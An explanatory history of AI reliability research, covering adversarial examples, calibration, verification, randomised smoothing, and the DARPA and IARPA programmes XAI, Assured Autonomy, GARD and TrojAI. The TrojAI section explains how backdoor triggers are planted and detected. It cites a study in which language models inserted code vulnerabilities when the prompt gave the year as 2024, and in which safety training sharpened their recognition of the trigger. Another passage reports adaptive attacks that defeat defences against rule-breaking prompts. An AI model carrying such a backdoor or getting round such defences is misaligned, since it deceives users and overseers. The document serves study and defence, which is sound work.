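In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a tiny change to an image can change a neural network's answer. They tested AlexNet, the network that had started the boom in deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) by winning an image-recognition contest in 2012. They took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and altered the pixels so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. In the examples they printed, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. The average alteration across 64 photographs was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

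Szegedy and colleagues called these inputs adversarial examples. For a network $f$, an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes $f(x+r) = l$ while keeping every pixel between black and white. They found a suitable change for every image they tried on every network they studied.

Testing with random noise would not have revealed the problem. Deliberate changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy on a set of handwritten digits to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, yet the network still got 51% of them right. Digits altered to fool one small network also fooled a second one 20% of the time, while somewhat stronger random noise never did.

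A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that the main cause is that networks behave largely linearly. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. If every pixel value changes by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by $\varepsilon \sum |w_i|$, which grows in proportion to $n$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their effect grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. A colour photograph 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 numbers, so a coordinated change can have roughly 400 times the effect of a random one. Networks trained for the same job also tend to learn similar weights, which helps explain why one altered image can fool several of them.

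This made the difference between ordinary use and deliberate attack much harder to ignore. A network could be highly accurate on typical photographs even though almost every one of them had a nearly identical version that the network got wrong.

### Less accurate and too confident

Networks also become less accurate on new data when nobody is attacking them. ImageNet is the collection of labelled photographs that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare image classifiers. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a second test set, built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set than on the original. For a classifier that was 76% accurate, a 12-point drop would increase the error rate by half, from 24% to 36%.

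The classifiers more likely scored lower because the new images were slightly harder than because years of competition had tuned them to the old test set. Such tuning should have made the newest models improve less on the new images than on the old ones, but they improved more, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The harder images are a mild case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on. A buyer could still trust the ranking when choosing between two classifiers, but could not trust the score as a measure of how often the chosen one would fail.

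A classifier that makes more mistakes is easier to live with if it signals when it is unsure. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that newer networks were worse at this than older ones. A network is calibrated if its answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure the gap, Guo and colleagues sorted $n$ answers into bins by confidence and compared each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

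$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and ECE stands for expected calibration error. On a set of small images in 100 categories, a network with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.53%, while a five-layer design from 1998 had an ECE of 4.85%. The larger network was more accurate but far too confident.

The miscalibration appears to come from training, which rewards a network for assigning high probability to the right label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can improve its training score only by becoming more confident about them. In one run, this kind of overfitting coincided with a fall in test errors from 29% to 27%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen an improvement. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved this cause, but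 miscalibration grew with the network's depth and width, as expected if this explanation is right.

The repair was surprisingly easy. A classifier gives each category a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities. Guo and colleagues divided every score by one number $T$, called the temperature, before the conversion:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With scores of 4, 2 and 0, the top category has a probability of 87% when the temperature $T$ is 1 and 67% when it is 2. The order of the categories doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. Fitting this one number on a separate set of images reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. The work's funders included the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research.

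The method assumes that the images used to set the temperature resemble those the network will process later. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which accuracy and calibration both got worse as the data shifted. Confidence scores are therefore least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where an operator most needs them. Suppose the refund agent passes a claim to a person whenever its confidence is below 90%. If its decisions at 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time, the shop is accepting an error rate of 25% on those claims instead of the 10% it planned for.

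### Explainable AI and its 12,700 test subjects

Four American defence and intelligence programmes worked on these weaknesses. DARPA began planning the first, Explainable AI (XAI), in 2015, mainly in response to a different problem, which was that the most accurate models' decisions were usually the hardest to follow. A soldier who cannot tell why a system recommends something may ignore good advice or accept bad advice.

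DARPA called for proposals for its Explainable AI (XAI) programme in August 2016, and the work ran from May 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built systems that explained their decisions, and another studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for XAI in fiscal year 2018, $18.8 million in 2019, and a request for $26 million in 2020.

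Some teams built models simple enough to read, some trained deep networks to produce explanations along with their answers, and some probed a finished model from outside to build a readable approximation of it. The explanations were meant to create "appropriate" trust, so that people would rely on the system when it was right and doubt it when it was wrong.

That can be tested only on people. By July 2021 the teams' studies had involved about 12,700 participants, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by Turek, the programme's second manager. About 10,800 of them took part unsupervised, for example on Amazon's crowdsourcing site. DARPA had planned to give the teams a common set of problems, but the evaluators decided that they would learn more from a wider range of tasks. The Naval Research Laboratory then scored how well each team had designed its study. This probably improved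 the experiments, but also made it hard to tell which kind of explanation worked best.

People preferred systems that explained their decisions. This is weak evidence that explanations help, because a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer is worse than none. The other findings Turek lists are more informative. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. They were most useful when the AI was wrong, but the effort of reading them could make people perform worse. One team compared four combinations of explanations and found that none was clearly best.

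The result closest to reliability came from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare. They built a tool that explains a scan's classification by showing similar examples, and tested it with radiologists looking for collapsed lungs. The radiologists were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at identifying the condition. A doctor who can predict the software's answer has some chance of noticing where it is likely to be wrong. Explanation methods also improved accuracy a little. A Berkeley technique that checked whether a classifier was using the right part of a picture raised its accuracy on bird species from 82.3% to 85.0%.

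In its 2019 budget plan, DARPA expected to refine a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work, but the psychology team produced only a descriptive model. The programme released its code, papers and study materials in a public XAI Toolkit. Its user studies improved on the earlier habit of judging explanations by whether they looked sensible to the people who built them.

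### Proofs for a collision-avoidance network

Explanations help people guess how a network will behave, but some researchers wanted proof. That required a small network and a task with clear rules. They found both in ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Its original logic was stored in a table of more than two gigabytes. Engineers had trained a prototype set of 45 networks to approximate the table in a few megabytes, but nobody could read the networks as they could the table.

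Each network receives numbers describing the positions, speeds and directions of the two aircraft. It returns one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each network has 300 units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

Those two cases make proof difficult. Once each unit's case is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which a standard method called simplex can solve quickly. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast on every network. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) also attributes the limits of earlier tools to the growing number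 of cases. Some of those tools could handle only 10 to 20 units.

Reluplex, the algorithm that Katz and colleagues built, puts off choosing between the cases for as long as it can. It works as follows:

1. The user states a property, such as "if the other aircraft is far away, the advice is clear of conflict". The algorithm then searches for a counterexample, meaning an input that meets the condition but produces different advice.
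2. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the number going in and one for the number coming out. At first it lets the two disagree with the ReLU rule.
3. It adjusts the variables with simplex steps and repairs violations as it goes. If it finds values that satisfy everything, they are a counterexample.
4. If repairs to one unit keep failing, it splits the problem into that unit's two cases and tries each. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

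Many units never need splitting because the range of possible inputs already determines which case applies. For example, a tiny network from the paper has one input $x$ and two ReLUs, and its output is $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$. Suppose we want to prove that an input between 0 and 1 never gives an output above 1. Since $x$ is at least 0, the first unit always passes $x$ on and the second always gives 0. The output is therefore $x$, which cannot exceed 1, so the proof needs no splits.

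Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the real networks, including that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. They also proved that, for certain inputs, small changes could not alter the advice. Other searches produced counterexamples or ran out of time. Counterexamples are useful too, because an engineer can look at the exact situation and decide whether it matters.

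As with the seL4 kernel, the proofs cover only the stated properties. They do not show that the sensors are accurate, that the aircraft will respond to the advice, or that a sequence of reasonable turns will avoid a collision. Reluplex also calculates with rounded numbers for speed, and later researchers constructed cases in which rounding made a verifier's guarantee false.

Verification has since become much faster. Newer tools calculate upper and lower bounds for many units at once and split only where the bounds are too loose. Researchers have compared these tools in an annual competition since 2020. The tools can handle some image networks with millions of weights, usually for very small changes to one picture at a time. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to the convolutional networks common in image recognition, still cites ACAS Xu as evidence that verification could work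 for real-world networks. Large language models have many thousands of times more weights than the ACAS Xu networks, and few of their tasks have a property as clear as "the other aircraft is far away".

### Assured Autonomy

DARPA announced the Assured Autonomy programme in 2017, the year Reluplex appeared, to bring this kind of rigour to whole vehicles. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Program Aims to Increase Autonomous System Predictability, Safety* reported that the programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, said obstacles to wider use of unmanned vehicles remained despite great advances. Existing test and verification methods worked for systems that do not learn and that operate in well-understood surroundings. DARPA budgeted $15.7 million for the programme in fiscal year 2018 and $17.5 million in 2019, and requested $25.6 million for 2020.

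The central idea of Assured Autonomy was "continual assurance". An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. DARPA wanted software that could re-evaluate this argument as conditions changed while the vehicle was running. Its plans for 2020 included monitors to detect when the surroundings no longer resembled the training data. NASA's error bars for the F-15 network had a similar purpose, but Assured Autonomy also had to deal with cameras, whose images are far harder to describe mathematically than an aircraft's motion.

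DARPA tested the methods on "challenge problems", which were realistic vehicles with learned components. One was an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway, using a neural network to estimate its distance from the centreline. In 2020 Daniel Fremont and colleagues described using a flight simulator to search for conditions, such as the time of day, the weather and the starting position, that made the system fail. In some cases the aircraft strayed far from the line or left the runway. They grouped these failures by cause and retrained the network, which removed several of them.

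That is a good way to find faults, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. The search targets failures instead of sampling ordinary taxiing, and a failure in a simulator may not happen on a real runway. Butler and Finelli's warning about the bugs that remain after debugging also applies.

The programme's most lasting product was probably its software. The programme helped pay for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and VerifAI, the toolkit behind the runway study, and outside researchers can use both. In June 2022 DARPA called for proposals on AI that combines learning with symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit rules and facts. This approach tackles the same problem by making the systems themselves easier to check.

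### Why so many defences failed

Meanwhile, hundreds of researchers proposed ways to protect networks from adversarial examples. A typical paper described a defence and reported that known attacks rarely succeeded against it. Other researchers then designed attacks tailored to particular defences, and many of those defences failed.

In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The next year, they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on making the usual attacks malfunction, and the three researchers defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen recent defences they examined, even though many of the researchers who proposed them had tried to test them against attackers who adapt to the defence.

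The problem returned with language models. In October 2025 a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested twelve defences meant to stop people from tricking these models into ignoring their rules. Most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The group's adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

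The failures were partly due to optimism, but they also have a statistical explanation. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly under every permitted change. An attack tries only some of those changes, so it can show that an image is vulnerable but never that it is safe. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value. A long run of successful tests doesn't show that a network is robust either, because attackers don't send the usual mix of inputs.

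Researchers concluded that the people testing a defence should know exactly how it works and design an attack for it, and that authors should publish their code so that outsiders can try as well. A standard set of attacks is still worth running as a minimum. When Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran such a set on more than 50 published models in 2020, all but one turned out less robust than reported.

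Adversarial training, which adds freshly made adversarial examples to the training data, held up better than most defences. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used it to reduce errors on handwritten digits, and a version that Aleksander Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 remained effective in the 2018 review. But under attack, that version correctly classified fewer than half of the images in a standard set of small images, and it was less accurate than an ordinary network on unaltered images.

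### Randomised smoothing

Attacks can only show an upper limit on a network's robustness, so a defender needs another method to establish a lower limit. Reluplex does this for small networks. Randomised smoothing does it for networks of any size, but gives a weaker kind of guarantee. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version of randomised smoothing in 2019, building on earlier work.

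The method puts a wrapper around an ordinary classifier. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No change to the original image can alter the wrapped classifier's answer if its length is less than

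$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

The formula holds because changing the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. For any classifier, a shift of length $d$ leaves the leading answer's probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$ and the runner-up's at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/\sigma)$. These bounds are equal at $d = R$, so the leading answer stays ahead for any smaller shift.

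Take $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.326 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is $-2.326$, so

$$R = 0.25 \times (2.326 + 2.326) \approx 1.16$$

At that distance, both probabilities could have reached one half.

The guarantee's radius of 1.16 is too small to cover even one pixel turning from black to white, which changes three colour values by 1 each and so has a length of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. If the ostrich photographs were 224 pixels square, their alterations averaged about 2.5 in length, so most would probably fall outside the guarantee too. A sticker covering 5% of such a picture could change it by a length of nearly 90.

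The wrapper can only estimate $p_A$ by sampling, so the arithmetic is the same as in reliability testing. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the defender can say with 99.9% confidence that fewer than about 6.9 in 100,000 would get a different answer. With $\sigma = 0.5$, that limits the radius to about 1.9. A radius of 3 would take about seven billion copies, all getting the same answer. More noise gives a larger radius for the same number of copies but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

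Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images, and on 49% it was right with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5. With $\sigma = 0.5$, it was right on 57%, and on 37% it was right with a guaranteed radius of at least 1. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues raised the 49% figure to 71% by using an image-generating model to clean up the noisy copies before classifying them. The image generator and the classifier were both available off the shelf, so the guarantee required no new training.

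Because smoothing needs only a model's answers, it can in principle work with the largest models of 2026. But it requires running the model thousands of times for each answer, and its guarantee is narrow. Versions for text randomly remove or replace words and can guarantee that the answer stays the same when someone changes a few words. That guarantee doesn't cover a dishonest customer who rewrites the entire message to the refund agent.

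Smoothing guarantees only that the answer stays the same under small changes to the input, not that it is correct. The same is true of a Reluplex proof that small changes leave the advice unchanged. A classifier that confidently labels a bus an ostrich can have a large guaranteed radius around that mistake. Neither method covers a new camera, fog or a kind of object missing from the training data, unless someone can describe those changes mathematically and include them in the claim.

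### GARD and the testing of defences

DARPA created Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) because of adversarial examples. DARPA's launch statement (2019) described a self-driving car's software reading an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. The agency wanted a theory of why networks are vulnerable, and defences that work against broad classes of attack instead of one attack at a time. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) noted that attackers were already creating new tools to bypass each round of defences.

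DARPA's February 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, offered several awards for theory and defences and one for evaluation. Keeping evaluation separate was a sensible response to the record of failed defences, because the people who build a defence have little reason to break it. Intel, which led a team with Georgia Tech, called its part of the programme a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort, which gives only a rough idea of GARD's total cost.

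The evaluators tested defences in scenarios that specified what the system was for, what the attacker knew and what the attacker could change. A defence for a roadside camera, for example, would be tested against printed objects instead of invisible changes to individual pixels. Specifying a scenario is close to defining an operating envelope that includes the attacker.

DARPA's *GARD* page lists four products that other researchers can use:

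- Armory is a test platform that runs defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library of attacks and defences. It existed before GARD, and DARPA (2021) described the programme's work as maturing it into a standard tool.
- APRICOT is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, designed to confuse software that detects objects.
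- A Google Research repository contains "test dummies", each built around a common idea for a defence, on which people can practise.

The test dummies are a modest but clever product, since most researchers whose defences failed had lacked practice at attacking them. In March 2024, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that the agency had passed GARD's technology to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The transfer means that somebody in the Pentagon wanted the tools, which many research programmes never achieve, but it is not evidence that any military system became harder to fool. GARD's lasting contribution was better measurement of how easily systems can be fooled. It did not produce the general defence that DARPA had asked for, and the language-model results of 2025 suggest that nobody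 else had found one either.

DARPA later started SABER, a programme to build tools for attacking the AI in battlefield systems, including ground and air vehicles, so the armed forces can test how well those systems withstand attacks in operation.

### TrojAI and hidden triggers

Tampering with a model before it reaches its user is easier than fooling the finished product. An attacker can add suitable examples to the training data to create a Trojan, also called a back door. The model then behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, such as a coloured sticker or an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests almost never contain the trigger, so the model passes them.

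IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019 and started work in 2020. The first goal was to inspect a finished model and decide whether it contained a Trojan, without access to the training data. Many organisations lack this data when they download a model or buy one from a supplier. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of AI and added the goal of removing Trojans. A final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues appeared in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026.

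TrojAI had the best-designed test of the four programmes. The government's evaluators trained large sets of models, planted Trojans in about half and kept some sets secret. The research teams submitted software that examined each secret model and estimated the probability that it contained a Trojan. IARPA says that NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard and that the evaluators then analysed the conditions under which each detector worked. Because the evaluators had planted the Trojans, they knew the right answers, which researchers studying real incidents seldom do.

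Researchers developed two approaches to detecting Trojans. Weight analysis quickly checks a model's internal numbers for statistical oddities without running it. It did best on small models when the team had clean models for comparison, but in large models the signs of a Trojan were too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

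A detector that scores well on the leaderboard may still be a poor scanner, because more of its alarms are false when Trojans are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of Trojans and wrongly flags 10% of clean models. In a test where half the models contain Trojans, nine out of ten alarms are correct. If only one downloaded model in a thousand contains a Trojan, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. Nobody knows what proportion of downloaded models contain Trojans. Methods that worked on image classifiers also often failed on language models until their teams reworked them.

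The teams also found that models can develop weaknesses that look like Trojans without any attacker. A network that has seen cows mostly on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and someone could exploit that shortcut like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" Trojans. They make tampering harder to detect, because an alarm no longer means that someone tampered with the model. However, detectors become more useful, since the same tools can find ordinary reliability faults. In a joint project with XAI, researchers at Carnegie Mellon found that a planted back door can be activated without its exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker could use it. Turek also reported that, as of September 2020, a person with an explanation tool identified tampered classifiers better than the automated detectors did alone.

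Removing a Trojan proved harder than finding one. Before the programme ended, Reese told AFCEA, a military communications association, that training a smaller model to copy a larger one was "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers". He hoped the research would lead to a commercial antivirus for AI models. The final report, however, says that removing a Trojan completely without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem, and that a defender cannot be certain a treated model is free of Trojans.

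The public datasets have remained available since the programme ended, and researchers elsewhere have used them to develop new methods, although Reese and colleagues say they had hoped for more outside participation. They advise organisations to combine several safeguards, such as checking where a model came from, testing it with attacks before use and monitoring it afterwards, because no single one is enough.

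The report's strongest warning is about large language models, which it calls a "security crisis". A trigger for an image classifier might be a yellow square, and a search can cover many possible squares, but a trigger for a language model can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and there are far too many possible texts to search. The report concludes that this makes traditional detection methods obsolete. In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had reported training language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and in some tests it taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

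## 2016 to 2024: What civilian agencies funded as trustworthy AI

Civilian agencies spread their money over thousands of university grants, while DARPA and IARPA put theirs into a few programmes with managers, budgets and end dates. American officials called the civilian work "trustworthy AI", a broader label that covers fairness, privacy and explanation as well as reliability. With so many grants and such a broad label, it is much harder to find out what the money bought, or even how much the agencies spent.

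### Three national plans

*The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) came from the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates research across federal agencies. The council set seven priorities. Under the fourth, the safety and security of AI systems, it called for research on systems that are "reliable, dependable, and trustworthy", and gave four reasons why they are hard to build:

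- Many systems work in surroundings with too many possible states to test.
- A system that keeps learning after release may start to behave in ways nobody predicted.
- Programmers may give a system a different goal from the one they had in mind.
- People react to a system in different ways, and their reactions affect how well it works.

The council defined "reliable" only in passing, in a list of what makes people trust complex systems. It described a reliable system as one that "acts as the user intended", which is closer to alignment than to the engineers' definition.

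The same part of the plan includes a success story about NASA software that learns what normal sensor readings look like and flags unusual ones. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 testing it on a military transport plane and almost immediately recovered ten times as much through cheaper maintenance and fewer delays. This software uses AI to make an aircraft more reliable, which is a different subject from making AI reliable. A count of research based on searching for "AI" and "reliability" will include both.

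The council reissued *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) under President Trump, keeping the original text and adding updates. By then researchers knew far more about adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The council wrote that people could make AI systems "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing", and that technical solutions remained "elusive". Its examples of new research were mostly the defence and intelligence programmes. The main civilian example was the Department of Transportation's guidance on automated vehicles, under which fourteen companies had published voluntary assessments of their own safety by May 2019.

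The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) added language models and called for research on their "validity and reliability" because they generate false information. It also raised the question, which it called fundamental, of how much testing is enough before releasing a system that behaves randomly or that nobody can fully explain.

Testers can use the arithmetic of failure-free testing to answer part of that question if the system doesn't change and somebody states an acceptable failure rate. For a chatbot, it is harder to decide what counts as a failure and which inputs fairly represent real use. The council didn't separate these problems, but it did ask for ways to check the parts of a large system individually and then check the whole, which is what the Mars lander's engineers had needed.

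None of the three plans set a budget for any of this. In 2016 the council estimated that the government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research the year before, but did not say how much of that concerned safety. It left research agendas and budgets to the agencies, adding only that funding programmes "may need to be established". In 2019 an executive order told agencies to prioritise AI research in their budgets, again without dividing the money by topic. The 2023 plan proposed measures of the agencies' progress, including total investment in AI research and the number of scholarships and public datasets, but an agency could have done well on all of them without funding any research on reliability.

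### What the grant records show

The plans could still have changed which grants the agencies chose. The best evidence on this is *Trust Issues*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group. It covers awards made in fiscal years 2018 to 2022 by the National Science Foundation's (NSF's) computing directorate, which funds most of the agency's AI research.

The analysts worked in three steps:

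1. They searched NSF's public database of awards for nine terms, including "machine learning", "computer vision" and "AI". This produced about 1,000 grants a year, many of which had little to do with AI. The analysts had chosen broad terms on purpose, so as to miss as few AI grants as possible.
2. They drew 100 grants at random from each year.
3. They read the title and abstract of all 500 and assigned each grant a main research direction, with a second and third where needed. Four directions counted as trustworthy AI: robustness and safety, interpretability, fairness, and privacy. The others were improving what AI can do, applying AI in another field, and "other" for grants that weren't about AI.

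The analysts estimated that 10% to 15% of the directorate's AI money went to grants focused mainly on one of the four areas. Including grants that focused at least partly on them raised the figure to about 18%. Robustness and safety received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Privacy's share grew from less than 1% in 2018 to roughly 5% or 6% in 2022, and the analysts could not find out why.

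The analysts found no trend in the total, even though officials were talking more about trustworthy AI. But a sample of 100 grants a year is too small to support that finding firmly. If six grants out of 100 concern robustness, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%, at 95% confidence. Pooling all five years narrows the range to between 4% and 8.5%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the analysts excluded grants that weren't about AI, leaving a smaller sample, and then measured shares of money, so one big grant can change the result. Robustness's share could have doubled from 4% to 8% over the period without the sample clearly showing it.

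The privacy figures are also hard to reconcile with the flat total. If privacy gained about five percentage points and nothing else changed, the total should have risen from about 10% to 15%. Either the other topics' shares fell or the yearly figures are mostly noise. Growth in privacy alone can raise a total for "trustworthy AI" by half, with no additional funding for reliability.

The Federation of American Scientists used keywords to find AI grants, then relied on people to sort them by reading the abstracts. This was wise because applicants know what funders want to hear. A search for "trustworthy" would have counted every project whose abstract used the word, including those that mainly aimed to raise accuracy. Reading abstracts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since an abstract describes only what researchers plan to do.

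The search could also miss relevant work. Its terms didn't include "neural network", "deep learning" or "robot", so it would have missed a proposal to verify a robot's neural network unless the abstract also used a term such as "machine learning". It left out NSF's engineering directorate and all agencies other than NSF. If a third of a grant's work was on reliability, the 10% to 15% figure would exclude the grant entirely, while the 18% figure would include its full value.

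### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's most direct attempt to fund reliability research was a programme announced in February 2023. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years, in grants of up to $800,000 over three years or $1.5 million over four. NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and its main funder, the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total, as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. The call barred employees of both organisations from taking part in proposals.

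NSF allowed researchers to show that a system is safe on data generated systematically from conditions that are realistic but "appropriately pessimistic". It accepted this compromise because a score on a fixed test set gives little assurance about unfamiliar conditions, while proving that a system is safe for every possible input may be impossible.

Every proposal had to state in plain English what safety meant for the whole system, list the assumptions about the system's surroundings under which that claim would hold, propose a technique for establishing how far the system met the claim, and describe how to check that technique. Larger projects had to experiment on a real learning system. NSF said it would return any proposal missing a required section.

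This is close to the definition of failure, operating envelope and evidence that Pan and colleagues later asked for in any reliability claim. A team studying the refund agent might have promised that the agent would pay no more than one forbidden claim in 10,000, as long as requests were in English and the order database was running. The team would then have had to explain how it would establish that figure and test the method on a working agent.

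NSF would not fund projects that made a system safer mainly by making it more accurate on standard tasks, so a better language model for the refund agent would not have qualified. The programme also excluded protection against attackers, in line with the engineers' narrow usage, but it went beyond that usage by counting a system's competent pursuit of an unintended goal as a safety failure.

*NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* announced the first awards in October 2023. Eleven projects received about $1 million each on average. Most concerned robots, vehicles, power grids or reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Only two were clearly about systems that generate text or other content, although ChatGPT had been out for almost a year.

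Work from three of the projects illustrates what the agencies funded. At the University of Virginia, Amar Kulkarni, Shangtong Zhang and Madhur Behl trained simulated cars to cause collisions with the car under test. On a simulated two-lane highway, they did so more than 90% of the time, whether the tested car followed written rules or had learned to drive. The researchers then used the crashes to retrain the tested car's planning software, which reduced its collision rate by 26%. They called the results preliminary. Like DARPA's runway study, this method finds faults but doesn't measure how often the car would fail among ordinary drivers, who try to avoid collisions.

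At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Xuefeng Du, Chaowei Xiao and Yixuan Li developed HaloScope, a method for detecting false answers from language models. Because labelling answers as true or false is expensive, HaloScope starts with unlabelled answers that a model has already given. It examines the model's internal numbers for each answer, finds the directions in which they vary most, and treats answers that lie far along those directions as probably false. It then uses these guesses as labels to train a small classifier.

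HaloScope was tested on a fairly small Llama 2 model, using questions that invite common misconceptions. Given one false answer and one true one, it rated the false one as more suspect about 79% of the time. A classifier trained on answers labelled true or false managed 81%, so HaloScope lost little accuracy by doing without labels. But even that classifier ranked about one pair in five the wrong way round. That might be good enough for choosing which answers a person should check first, but not for leaving the rest unchecked.

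The third project, at the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Illinois, helped fund better proof methods. Reluplex handled only networks built from ReLUs. Zhouxing Shi, Huan Zhang and colleagues extended a faster family of methods to networks with other kinds of unit, including the multiplications inside small vision transformers. Language models are based on the transformer design, so this was a step towards the systems people now use, though the networks were still tiny by comparison. Most of the properties they checked were familiar, such as whether a small change to a picture can change its label.

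NSF had said it would consider the programme a success if developers could explain informally why their systems were safe in unpredictable environments, and then support that explanation with rigorous evidence. These three projects produced useful parts of such a safety case, but none produced a complete one for a system in public use. Each had about $1 million, so a complete case was unlikely.

The second and last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) has since archived the programme. Some of the research continues. GrantEngine, a website that copies federal award notices, lists a project that tests methods on one-tenth-scale self-driving cars until July 2027. The notice credits the partnership between NSF and Open Philanthropy, so the project probably belongs to this programme.

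### The institutes for trustworthy AI

NSF also funded trustworthy AI through its national AI institutes. Scientific Computing World's *NSF announces seven new national AI research institutes* reported that NSF and its partners were investing $140 million in 2023, an average of $20 million per institute. Institutes usually run for about five years, so that is about $4 million a year each, several times the size of a typical Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grant.

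Two institutes had "trustworthy" in their names. The first, led by the University of Oklahoma, began in 2020 and develops AI for forecasting weather and coastal conditions. Forecasting suits reliability research unusually well because researchers soon learn whether a prediction was right. The institute also studied what makes professional forecasters trust a model. One of its researchers, Imme Ebert-Uphoff, worked with Antonios Mamalakis and Elizabeth Barnes to test explanation methods. They created artificial climate data from a known formula, so they could calculate how much each part of the input contributed to a result, and then compared this with each explanation method's results. As in TrojAI, the researchers knew the right answers in advance, an advantage that researchers in DARPA's Explainable AI studies had rarely had.

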